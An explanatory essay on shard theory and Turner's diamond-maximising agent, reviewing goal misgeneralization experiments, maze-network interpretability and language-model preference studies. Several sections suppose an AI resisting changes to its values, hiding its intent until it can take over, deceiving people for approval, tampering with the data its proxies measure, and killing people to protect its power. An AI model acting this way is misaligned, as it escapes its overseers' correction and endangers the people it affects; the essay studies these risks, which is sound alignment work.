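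Some human values seem to survive discoveries of this kind. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares expects that if children were going to move to silicon and no longer have genomes, parents who love them wouldn't protest that this destroyed almost everything of value. Parental love developed among creatures made of cells, but it can extend to children made of something else because it doesn't depend on their genes.

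A desire for diamonds to exist should survive the agent's discovery just as easily, since it doesn't refer to the agent's body. The subshards for being near diamonds and seeing them are more at risk. The trainers could perhaps reduce that risk by telling the agent what it is while they are still rewarding it for approaching diamonds. The rewards could then connect the old subshards to its new picture of itself. But an agent that knows what it is may also work out that it is in training, and Turner wanted the sapphire trials finished before that happened.

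### Too early or too late

The goal-preservation argument also applies to unintended values. An agent that cares about shiny objects will resist becoming one that cares about diamonds. Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, therefore argued that shard theory's plan for alignment depends on timing. He was discussing an AI meant to learn human values, but the same difficulty applies to diamonds. If the agent starts to reflect too early, it will lock in simple goals that its trainers didn't intend, and if it starts too late, it will already have learned to exploit flaws in the rewards. Steiner asked how the trainers would know when the AI's values should lock in, and how they would control the timing.

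He used "lock-in" to mean whatever stops an agent from sliding towards maximising its reward exactly as the trainers wrote it. The human equivalent is avoiding heroin because it would so strongly stimulate the brain's reward circuitry. One reader doubted that this was such a problem, since reflective people keep revising their moral views as they learn. Steiner replied that something can work out well in people without happening by default in an AI. He also said he would be surprised if current experiments could predict when an agent would start acting to preserve its goals.

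In Turner's story, events happen in a favourable order. The agent goes through the contrast trials, then the long curriculum, and only then comes to understand its own training. Turner thinks this reflection could arrive earlier if the trainers train the agent to predict its own future activity, so they may be able to delay it by leaving that exercise out. But late reflection could also put the diamond concept at risk. Kokotajlo suspected that gradient starvation might fail to protect the concept, in which case only the agent's own wish to keep it would stop stranger and more efficient concepts from replacing it.

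Turner thought value formation might be robust enough that the obvious training methods would work, even if nobody could be confident of this beforehand. Steiner answered that a process is robust only to some range of choices, and that people who don't know which choices matter can easily make one outside that range. This seems right, and it means the trainers can't rely on the agent's resistance to drift until they have checked which value it would defend.

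### How people came to have fewer children

A value can also lose influence without anyone deciding against it. In the exchange about human evolution under Soares's reply, the reader who thought the original aim was fading gave several causes besides contraception. Technology has helped people satisfy other desires, such as those for consumer goods and pets, more than it has helped them raise children. Religions that encouraged large families have lost their hold on many people. Some people reject having children on principle, to protect the climate or prevent suffering, but most of these causes don't require anyone to stop valuing children.

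The same reader pointed out that a birth rate below replacement still tends towards no descendants in the long run. A stable population needs 2.1 children per woman, so at 1.5 each generation is about 71% as large as the one before. After ten generations, about 3.5% of the original number remain.

The other side replied that people who still choose to have large families seem to value children for their own sake. If their children tend to do the same, their descendants will eventually make up most of the population. This is a good answer about humanity, but it applies poorly to a single agent. If the agent's diamond value fades, there is no minority that still values diamonds and could grow to replace it, unless the agent has divided itself into copies that develop separately.

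The link between birth rates, education and income is also less simple than the exchange suggested. *Kids Are Normal Goods for Both Genders* analyses American survey data and finds that more education is associated with fewer children, while among people with the same amount of education, those with higher incomes have more. These are only correlations, but they suggest that wealth alone may not displace an old value, and that the other things people learn to want, or the careers they train for, may matter more.

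The same could happen to the diamond agent. Suppose a day spent making diamonds scores 10 and a day spent on games scores 5, so it makes diamonds. It then invents much better games, which score 20 a day, and plays all the time. The diamond shard still gives a day of making diamonds a score of 10, so a check for value drift would not detect the problem. The shard would have counted against inventing the games only if the agent had foreseen the result. If an hour of play a day is enough for the agent, it loses only that hour of diamond-making.

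### Which diamond value lasts longest?

Suppose an update would double everything an agent can make but has a 10% chance of erasing its diamond value, in which case it would keep and make no diamonds. A maximiser that expects a million diamonds if it refuses would accept, because accepting raises the expected number to 1.8 million. A satisficer that wants 1,000 diamonds, and has a 99.9% chance of keeping the ones in its vaults if it refuses, would refuse, because accepting lowers its chance of having enough to at most 90%. The diamond value alone decides in both of these agents, but in a context-bound agent other learned values, or shards, also affect the decision. Suppose the other shards favour the update with a weight of 2, and the diamond shard opposes it with a weight of 5 multiplied by its activation, which is 1 when a diamond is in view and 0.01 otherwise. This agent would refuse the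 update when a diamond is in view and accept it otherwise.

| Agent | Score for refusing | Score for accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1,000,000 | 1,800,000 | Accept |
| Satisficer | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Refuse |
| Context-bound, diamond in view | 0 | −3 | Refuse |
| Context-bound, no diamond in view | 0 | 1.95 | Accept |

The maximiser will risk its own diamond value to get more diamonds. If it gets the same offer ten times, it accepts each time, and its expected number of diamonds rises to 357 million while the chance that its diamond value survives falls to 35%. In practice, the doubling would end when matter ran out, and an agent with no rivals could test each update until the risk was tiny. An agent in a race with others might not have time for that. The satisficer would gain little from a more powerful successor and could lose a lot if that successor was unreliable,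 so its diamond value is safer, as long as its other shards don't favour the upgrade too strongly.

The context-bound value has an advantage during ordinary training, because rewards the agent earns while a shard is inactive barely change that shard's bids. These rewards can still damage the shard incidentally, through connections it shares with more active shards.

Self-modification is much more dangerous for it. Turner describes a man who is kind and considerate except in one holiday home, where he becomes angry and abusive towards his wife. If he starts out elsewhere and knows how he behaves in that house, he will stay away from it and try to rid himself of the anger. He makes this decision based on his kinder values, while the anger is inactive and can't influence him. The agent in the bare office could remove its pleasure in looking at diamonds in the same way, even though that pleasure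 is harmless.

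## What have experiments shown about values in trained systems?

Nobody appears to have trained a reflective agent with a diamond shard. To test Turner's story directly, researchers would have to reward an agent for reaching diamonds in many kinds of task, let it inspect and edit its own values, and then observe how it acted regarding diamonds it couldn't see. The evidence so far is indirect and comes from small networks that learned to play video games and from language models that answered questions or managed imaginary resources.

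### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on simple video games, then changed the games to see what the agents had learned to pursue. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

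The coin did influence the agents slightly. They missed it less often than the researchers estimated they would if they couldn't see it. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents were far more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that if the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent could later find it anywhere.

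These results are encouraging for Turner's curriculum, which relies on variety to broaden the diamond shard, but the amount of variety an agent needs seems to depend on the task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put a piece of cheese in the top right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position over a wider region during training helped, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

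In another maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had never separated the colour from the shape. Turner's sapphire trials are meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but the trainers have to think of the right contrasts.

A game with keys and chests bears more directly on whether a learned value levels off. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then reversed the ratio. With ten keys and five chests, for example, five keys were worthless, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner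 of the screen, which only showed how many it already had.

An agent that wanted just enough keys would have stopped at five. The result suggests that a value won't develop an upper limit unless training makes extra units useless, and Turner's curriculum never makes extra diamonds useless. But the mazes held too few keys to show whether the agent's desire for them would eventually have levelled off.

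Langosco and colleagues also found that the CoinRun agent's moves didn't match its own estimate of future reward. Their training method uses one learned part to choose moves and another to estimate how much reward is coming. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place with the highest estimate. We therefore can't infer an agent's aim from its internal estimate of reward. The mismatch is weak evidence about shards, though, because the estimate plays no part in choosing moves after training.

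### Two pulls in one maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, 2023) studied one of these maze networks more closely. Its trainers had always put the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. The researchers ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the routes to the cheese and the top right corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes and headed for the corner in many of the others.

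Whether the network reached the cheese depended on the maze. A simple statistical model using only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the model made about 38% fewer mistakes.

An agent with one fixed utility function could also go to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. Suppose it valued the cheese at 10 points and the corner at 6, and lost 1 point for each step. It would go to the cheese only if the walk there was no more than four steps longer than the walk to the corner. However, its choice would depend on the length of the walk, not on how close the cheese looked.

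The real network was affected by how close the cheese looked. Cheese that is 12 steps away can be just behind a wall, two squares from the mouse. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance helped to predict the network's choice even after they had allowed for the number of steps. They concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the pull towards it, which is very close to what Pope and Turner mean by an activation context. The pattern mostly held in more than a dozen networks whose training had put the cheese in regions of different sizes.

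This is the best experimental support for context-bound values, but the network is very different from Turner's agent. It has no memory and can't consider its own values. Each maze contained a single piece of cheese, so the experiment can't show whether the network would prefer ten pieces to one.

### What editing the network adds

Watching the mouse walk past the cheese doesn't show what is happening inside the network. The network may detect the cheese but be drawn more strongly to the corner, or it may not detect the cheese at all. Statistics from many mazes narrow down the possibilities, but they only show which maze features correlate with which choices. Researchers can test what causes a choice by changing the network's internal activity while keeping the maze the same.

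Mini and colleagues found 128 grids of numbers about halfway through the network, each laid out roughly like the maze. In 11 of them, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. The researchers ran the network on one maze and copied these 11 grids into its run on another. This changed the network's most likely move at the dividing square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. These 11 grids therefore affect behaviour mainly by recording where the cheese is.

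The researchers then raised a single number in one grid, out of 32,768 numbers in that part of the network. The mouse often walked to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese, though less often when the spot was far from the usual path to the corner. Moving the actual cheese drew the mouse to a spot more reliably, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

The researchers could also weaken one pull and strengthen the other. To find the activity that cheese adds, they subtracted the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. Removing this difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. A similar edit made it more likely to head for the top right, and the two edits did not interfere with each other when combined. We would expect this if the network adds up separate influences, as the score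 for plans does.

Not every edit had the expected effect. Adding the cheese activity a second time didn't make the network pursue cheese more, and subtracting the corner activity didn't make it avoid the corner. Removing the cheese activity often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the edit may change what the network registers rather than how much it values cheese. If so, adding the activity again would make no difference to a network that already registers the cheese, and the first result wouldn't show a ceiling on the value of cheese.

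Turner counts the maze network as evidence that real systems develop several situational shards, which is some of the confirmation he lacked when he stopped writing about shard theory. The network supports the beginning of his story but none of the later stages, in which the shards broaden, take part in planning and bargain with one another.

### Language models that rank everything

Turner expected language modelling to matter more in very capable AI than his kind of reinforcement learning, and researchers have tested language models' preferences much more widely. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions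 and swapped the order of the options.

From the answers, they estimated a utility for each outcome. Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated the utility of an outcome *x* as a bell curve with mean *μ*ₓ and standard deviation *σ*ₓ. The chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, for example, the model chooses *x* about 76% of the time. The better these curves predict the model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

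Larger models fitted this description better. They were also more decisive and seldom had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

This is the strongest evidence that training can produce something like a single utility function. No values handshake was involved, since none of the models noticed and repaired a conflict among its values. But coherence doesn't make the models maximisers, because a limited value can be just as coherent.

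The result is also weaker evidence against shards than it seems, because an agent that adds up its shards' bids is coherent too as long as the situation stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues always asked their questions in much the same situation, with no task for the model to do. Telling shards from a single utility function requires asking the same questions in different situations.

### The same question during another task

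Mazeika and colleagues found little effect when they translated or rephrased their questions or put unrelated text before them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) compared the choices that five models made among 50 outcomes during a writing task with the choices they made without one. The task was to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

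The overall order of the outcomes barely changed. The rankings from two settings had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But the list included outcomes as different as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and a model that gets such easy comparisons right will score highly however it ranks the rest. The order was less stable within narrower groups of outcomes, such as saving a life in one part of the world or another.

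The relative values of outcomes changed much more. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers calculated how much one was worth in terms of the other in each setting, then divided the highest figure by the lowest.

| Model | Outcomes whose rank changed significantly between some settings | Highest rate divided by lowest, for the median pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
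| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |
| Average | 60.8% | 2.47 |

The last column compares the two most extreme of the five settings. Two typical settings differed by a factor of about 1.55, some of which would come from random variation in the answers. But the task also seems to have an effect. In a companion experiment, Llama 3.3 70B compared countries on qualities such as culture and life expectancy. Changing the task significantly altered 37% of the sets of comparisons, while rephrasing the question altered 10%.

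Some of the shifts concerned AI systems. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing for a video blog, and for none in the other settings. Language models have also sometimes taken harmful actions in safety tests to protect a goal. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) studies this behaviour, but researchers had assigned the models that goal, and the models hadn't learned it as a value.

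Mazeika's and Trhlik's findings can both be right. A model may have coherent preferences within one setting and weigh things differently in another, as shard theory would predict. Of Trhlik's five models, the smallest was the least sensitive to the task and the most capable was the most sensitive, so capability doesn't obviously make values less dependent on context. Five models are too few to establish a trend, though.

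Alternatively, the model's values may stay the same while its guess about what the user wants changes. Someone who writes both school essays and video blogs for a living can express different opinions in each without changing her mind. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to distinguish between these explanations or check whether anyone could exploit the differences, for example by trading with a model in one setting and reversing the trade in another.

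### Principles and hard choices

Preferences also shift between general principles and particular cases. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares how ten models ranked ten basic human values when considering general statements, such as that everyone should have equal opportunities, and when choosing in a concrete conflict. In the concrete conflicts, the models tended to rank abstract values about how society should work lower and practical values about oneself and one's relationships higher.

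Turner's agent could face a similar difficulty if it reflected on its values in general terms, with no diamond in view. The models only answered questions, so the experiment can't show which set of values a model would keep if it could edit itself.

The values a model expresses can also vary with the length of its answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values behind models' short answers to everyday dilemmas with those behind longer answers, which had to include five or ten arguments. How well the two agreed depended on the number of arguments. Training the models towards intended values made their short and long answers more consistent, which suggests that training can make a value less dependent on the situation.

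An instruction can reverse a model's priorities. In *Geometry of Values* (2026), GPT-5-mini favoured justice over autonomy in about 70% of dilemmas, and did so in all five languages tested. When the researchers told it to put autonomy first, it mostly did. But when they told it to put honesty above justice, it chose honesty slightly less often than it had without the instruction, 61.8% of the time instead of 64.5%. Two much smaller models answered almost at random and often picked the first option.

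A model with a fixed utility function could still show a reversal like this. If it cares most about following instructions, it will rank justice above autonomy under one instruction and below it under another, while pursuing the same aim. Its values would depend on context only in the sense that a waiter's do when he brings one customer tea and another coffee.

Researchers have started to look for these priorities inside language models, as Mini and colleagues did in the maze network. If a model measures all its values on one scale, measurements from some conflicts should predict the outcomes of others. For example, if its internal activity puts honesty 1 point above helpfulness and helpfulness 1 point above autonomy, it should put honesty 2 points above autonomy. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) reports a test of this on five models. Measurements from some pairs of values did predict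 conflicts between other pairs, most successfully when helpfulness or autonomy was involved, but they failed for values that had few links to the rest. Adjusting one model's internal activity also changed how it resolved conflicts.

That puts these models somewhere between a single ranking and a collection of unrelated motivations. This is the closest the language-model studies come to the settlement in Turner's story, though any common scale here came from training rather than negotiation among the values. Values can share a common scale whether or not any of them has a ceiling.

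### Do long tasks make models less consistent?

A maximiser would have to pursue the same end through long chains of reasoning and action. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether language models' mistakes look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like random failures. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

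Researchers gave models science questions, software bugs to fix and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between attempts. Harder questions take longer, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much less consistent. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every attempt.

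Within one family of models, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second effect was less clear. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the determined pursuit of a bad goal.

These results are evidence against the idea that a capable model automatically becomes a single-minded maximiser. They don't favour settling for enough or wanting diamonds only in some situations, because "incoherence" here means randomness. An agent that always stopped to look at a nearby diamond and never thought about distant ones would not be incoherent in this sense.

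Even a very inconsistent agent can accumulate diamonds if it has a slight bias towards them. Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 separate tasks, each of which changes its stock of diamonds by a random amount with a standard deviation of one diamond, plus a steady 0.1 from its weak diamond value. If the trainers wanted no change, 99% of the error on each task is variance. Over all the tasks, the random changes mostly cancel out and typically leave the agent about 100 diamonds up or down, while the bias adds 1,000. In experiments, errors evidently didn't cancel like this within a single task, since variance made up more of the error as the task went on. But a model that starts each task afresh could still show a consistent preference over many tasks.

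The commercial models in the study also date from 2025, and more capable ones have since replaced them. Newer models may stay consistent for longer, even if they too become less consistent on tasks near the limit of their abilities.

### Holding to a limited target

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested something closer to a satisficer. They gave two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple games about managing resources. In one, the model had to keep a single quantity near a target while random events pushed it up and down. Each game lasted 100 steps, and each model played ten times. At every step the model could see its past actions and their rewards.

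Both models mostly succeeded with one target. With two independent targets, they often did well at first but then let one quantity grow far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second at almost every step. By the end, the second quantity was 227 above its target, while the first was still close to its target.

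In another run, GPT-4o mini added increasing amounts, starting with 20, 25 and 30. By step 99 it was adding 325 to a quantity already more than 10,000 above its target. The model earned one point for each unit it added but lost ten for each unit of excess, so at that step it gained 325 points and lost about 110,000.

The paper compares such failures to runaway optimisers. The comparison fits the growing quantity but not the model's reward, because an agent maximising its total points would have protected them by adding nothing. The paper also suggests that the model was copying the pattern of its earlier moves. This seems more likely here, because the additions rise by five each time, as if the model were continuing a number sequence. If so, the model may have lost track of what it was doing without ever coming to want more of the quantity.

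Another game had no targets, but the reward for each additional unit of either of two goods kept shrinking. The model could collect ten units per step and did best by keeping the two totals about equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, then put all ten units into the first good from step 11 onwards. It finished with 1,076 of the first and 154 of the second. It earned about 254 points for collecting the goods, compared with about 337 for an even split, and lost further points for the imbalance. Both models tended to neglect one of the goods, and a reminder to balance them helped but didn't solve the problem.

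A model can also fail by taking too little. In a game about harvesting a renewable resource, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, but GPT-4o mini let the resource reach its maximum and then harvested too little.

The experiment shows that behaviour can become unlimited even when the stated goal is limited. It can't show that a diamond agent would lose a limit it had learned, because the limits came from the instructions rather than the models' training. Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked for failures by reading the records and don't give overall failure rates, and some runs went well throughout.

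## Does a mixture of motives make the agent safer?

Turner picked diamonds because they are simpler than human values, but he ultimately wants an AI that treats people well. He thought many shards made this more likely, because the more interests the agent's bargaining includes, the more likely it is that some of them match ours. He also preferred a guaranteed 10% of the reachable universe to a 20% chance of all of it.

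### A small share or a gamble

Suppose each shard has a 5% chance of wanting what people want, and the shards divide the agent's resources equally.

| Number of shards | Chance that at least one matches, if the shards are independent | Chance that at least one matches, if they all succeed or fail together | Average share for matching shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 5% |
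| 50 | 92% | 5% | 5% |

Extra shards don't raise people's average share, because each new shard also makes the others' shares smaller. If the shards are independent, however, having more of them makes the result more predictable. With one shard, people get everything one time in 20 and otherwise nothing. With 50 shards, people usually get between 2% and 10%.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how someone feels about risk. In Turner's example, the gamble yields twice as much on average as the certain tenth. A person who mainly wants humanity to survive should take the tenth, while one who values every galaxy equally should gamble. A participant in a related discussion worried that leaving human values only a small share of the universe could itself be an existential catastrophe, because the future would be so much worse than it might have been.

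### What has to go right

Turner's argument has four premises. One of the shards must favour what is good for people, it must be active when the agent settles its values, it must be strong enough to affect the settlement, and each shard's share of the settlement must roughly match its strength. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 41%. The last premise is far from certain, since a weaker shard can end up with nothing when every shard's bid rises in proportion to its resources.

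Turner expected the trainers' intended value to become one of the agent's main values, not a minor shard that appeared by luck. He also thought it would be much easier to align part of an AI's motivation perfectly than to make sure none of its motives went wrong. That seems right, but it means people's safety depends mostly on how well the trainers produce that one value, and having many other shards adds little.

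### Shards that fail together

A mixture of shards doesn't necessarily produce mixed behaviour. Wentworth argued, in discussing fake diamonds, that shards that share an error can outvote the rest. In the same way, a party with 51% of the seats in a parliament can pass every law, and the other 49% may have no visible effect.

An agent that adds up bids gives minority shards somewhat more influence than a parliament does, because a weak shard can still win if its bid is large and the others' bids are small. A shard that bids strongly against harming people could therefore protect them when the other shards would gain little from the harm.

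Wentworth also worried about a plan that exploits every shard's flaws at once. If each shard is only a proxy, something that usually but not always goes along with what people want, the conditions that make one shard fail will probably make many fail in similar ways.

Suppose an AI chooses plans by adding up scores from four shards, each of which responds to a different sign of human wellbeing: smiles on camera, survey answers, medical records and a lack of complaints. A plan that helps people scores 7 from each shard, for a total of 28. The AI prefers it to a plan that only fakes the surveys, which scores 10 from one shard and 0 from the rest. But a plan to take over the network that carries all four kinds of data scores 10 from every shard, so the AI chooses it with a total of 40, even though people get nothing. Having four proxies therefore protects against faking one of them, but not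 against tampering with the network they all depend on.

Turner's reply about diamonds applies here too, since an agent that cares about people has no reason to look for ways to fake the data. The reply holds as long as the shards are about people, even if the agent sometimes misjudges what is good for them. But if training has produced shards about smiles and records, the agent can get what it wants by taking over the network. Trainers who themselves judge wellbeing by smiles and records will struggle to tell which kind of shard they have produced.

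### A veto on behalf of people

Wentworth could see a mixture of motives helping only through vetoes, and only if the shard that favoured people's interests was both intelligent and accurate.

An agent might propose a cheap power station that will poison a town's water in 30 years. A shard that responds only to obvious harm won't veto the plan, because it can't foresee the poisoning. An intelligent shard concerned with survey answers may foresee it, but won't veto the plan either if it also predicts that the agent will be writing the answers by then.

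A veto also protects people only from becoming worse off than they are when the agent's shards begin to bargain. If the agent has already seized the world's power supply by then, the veto can stop it from doing more harm but can't make it give the supply back.

Vetoes can also make an agent useless. If 20 shards each have a veto and each independently accepts 90% of plans, only about 12% of plans pass. Wentworth thought he could perhaps argue that training would favour this kind of bargaining even in fairly simple agents, but not with much confidence.

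### How accurate does the concern have to be?

The participant who worried about small shares also objected that a shard might have to care about people in exactly the right way, since one that cared only about their safety could lock them indoors for ever. If several shards cared about people, perhaps all of them would have to do so in the right way.

Turner thought this conflated two claims. One is that the agent's values must correctly judge every plan it could imagine, so that the plan it likes most is always good for people. He thought meeting this requirement was hopeless but also unnecessary, because he doesn't think realistic agents choose plans that way. The other is that people's fate may depend on many details of how the shards influence decisions, so that the agent has to learn a lot of "niceness parameters". Turner found this plausible and thought getting an agent to learn them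 might be very hard.

How hard it is to give an agent the right values depends on whether the details it gets right can make up for one it gets wrong. If 20 details all have to be right and each has an independent 95% chance, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. But Turner thinks human values consist of thousands of subshards, and that removing one wouldn't make them catastrophically wrong. For example, someone who lost all curiosity about strangers could still be kind to them. Small errors would do only a little damage if a trained agent's concern for people had that kind of redundancy, but nobody has shown that it would.

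### A thousand strange goals

Soares also expects the first advanced AIs to be tangled messes with no clearly separate goal. He and Turner agree that an AI will have many motives but disagree about what those motives will lead to.

Another participant made the point with the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with granite spheres. The argument that it would be dangerous applies equally if it has a thousand goals, all as alien as granite spheres. The argument assumes only that the AI pursues its goals effectively and has no special reason to benefit people. The AI doesn't have to be consistent. It could spend one second in five making spheres and the other four trying not to be switched off. It could also follow absolute rules that have nothing to do with people, such as never sending a command whose numerical code begins with 123.

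Someone more hopeful replied that an AI with many objectives would probably care about other agents, because cooperation benefits it and shards might therefore develop into a kind of morality. A critic answered that cooperation benefits an agent only if somebody can enforce it. Without enforcement, the parties are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. People can mistreat most animals without consequences, and often do. Pets are an exception, but they have little control over how they live.

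The critic later withdrew part of this. Developers can reward an AI's good behaviour directly and edit its network, which nobody can do to another person, so they may be able to produce cooperation without threatening punishment. The critic still expected people to lose much of their freedom over the following centuries, even under AIs that were on their side.

### Why Turner's agent kills everyone

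Turner's agent has many values and still kills everyone. Its only shard concerned with people is for human approval, and that shard is weak and tied to the setting of its early training, while the power-seeking shard is active almost everywhere.

Making the approval shard stronger might not help much. Suppose the agent considers killing everyone to remove a threat to its power and its diamonds. The other shards together add 30 points to the plan's score, and the approval shard, when fully active, subtracts 40. Among its original trainers, the agent therefore rejects the plan by 10 points. In an empty server hall, where the approval shard has an activation of 0.05, the shard subtracts only 2 points and the agent accepts the plan by 28. Approval is also a poor substitute for concern for people, because the agent might win approval by deceiving or threatening them.

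Limiting the diamond value wouldn't protect people either if the agent's other values gave it a strong enough reason to harm them. If the agent wanted only 1,000 diamonds, its power-seeking shard would still push it towards removing people who might interfere.

The agent's behaviour would give little warning of a takeover. By the time it can steal diamonds from its trainers, it is intelligent enough to see that doing so would be unwise, so it waits until it can take over.

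In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes an early period in which a mixture offers some protection. He expects AIs to begin with some values that people approve of, such as honesty and obedience, and some that they don't, such as stockpiling resources. He thinks a sudden betrayal is unlikely at that stage because it would conflict with many of these values. The undesirable values would mostly affect choices where the desirable ones had little bearing.

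The protection may disappear if the AI simplifies its values. For example, an AI that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might merge these into a single value, gaining influence over people. Its behaviour might not change straight away, because being helpful is a good way to gain influence. Some mergers would be good for people, such as one that turned human morality and cooperation with other AIs into benevolence towards all agents. But a merger can leave some shards with almost no power, so Ngo is sceptical of using shards to argue that the risk from AI is very low. The same scepticism seems right for Turner's story.

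### Three ways to endanger a town

Now suppose the agent lives near a town of 10,000 people. The danger to them depends on what has become of its diamond value.

An agent that wants endless diamonds competes with the town for resources such as energy and land, and could eventually use the carbon in its inhabitants' bodies. A person weighing 70 kilograms contains about 13 kilograms of carbon, enough for some 60,000 one-carat diamonds, and all the inhabitants together would yield about 600 million. If the diamond shard bids one point per diamond, it will outbid a shard that bids a million points against harming the town. The agent might use easier sources of carbon first, but that would only delay the harm.

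A limited concern for people can't reliably restrain such an agent. People would need a guaranteed share of resources that the agent wouldn't trade for any number of diamonds, or an absolute rule against harming them. The guarantee would have to be in place before the agent could do without people. The rule would have to cover indirect harm, such as harm done by machines the agent builds, because an agent with so much to gain will find any gap in the rule.

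An agent that wants only 1,000 diamonds has no use for the town's carbon, but it may treat the inhabitants as a threat to the diamonds it already has. If there is a 99% chance that the inhabitants will let it keep its diamonds, taking over can add at most 0.01 to its score. A shard that bids 0.02 against the takeover would then prevent it, provided no other shard favours the takeover.

Here a mixture of motives can protect people, because even a weak concern for them outweighs the small gain in security from a takeover. That concern has to be active whenever the agent considers how to protect its diamonds, and the agent's other values, above all its desire for power, have to be limited. The town can also reduce the danger cheaply by guaranteeing the agent its diamonds. If these protections fail, a takeover could be as deadly as one by an agent that wants endless diamonds.

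A context-bound agent is dangerous because its behaviour changes with its surroundings. Suppose it runs the town's water pumps, a job its other shards give 5 points, and a visitor walks in wearing a diamond ring. The diamond shard gives following the ring 8 points, so the agent leaves the pumps unattended. This could do serious harm, but the harm would probably be local, and the town could then ban diamonds from the pumping station.

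The risk is much greater if the agent's concern for people also depends on the situation. The agent might be considerate in a laboratory full of trainers but indifferent in an automated factory. Ngo makes a similar point with a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what he wants to do with power only after winning the election. He may have been sincere during the campaign, in which case testing him for dishonesty wouldn't have helped.

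To protect people from this agent, the trainers would have to make its concern for people active in every situation, including when it is alone and when it reflects on its values. They would also have to check that they had succeeded. One reader of Soares's reply to Turner suggested training a million AIs with different reward functions and studying how their values turned out. The trainers could try to make the AIs care about bananas and chairs as well as diamonds, and use tools that inspect or edit networks to remove some shards and train others. The reader acknowledged that the best-seeming AIs might only be better liars, so the plan would depend on reliable ways to look inside them.

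A safer mixture would combine a concern for people that is active everywhere with limited or local desires for everything else. Turner's training does the opposite, because it aims to produce diamonds. Trainers could instead try to end every task with somebody better off, and reward the agent for that, but they would make more mistakes than when rewarding it for diamonds. Wentworth thought that rewarding an agent for diamonds without a single error was difficult but perhaps possible, whereas people judging human values would obviously make errors. Turner agreed that his story would be harder to tell about human values but still thought it could be told.
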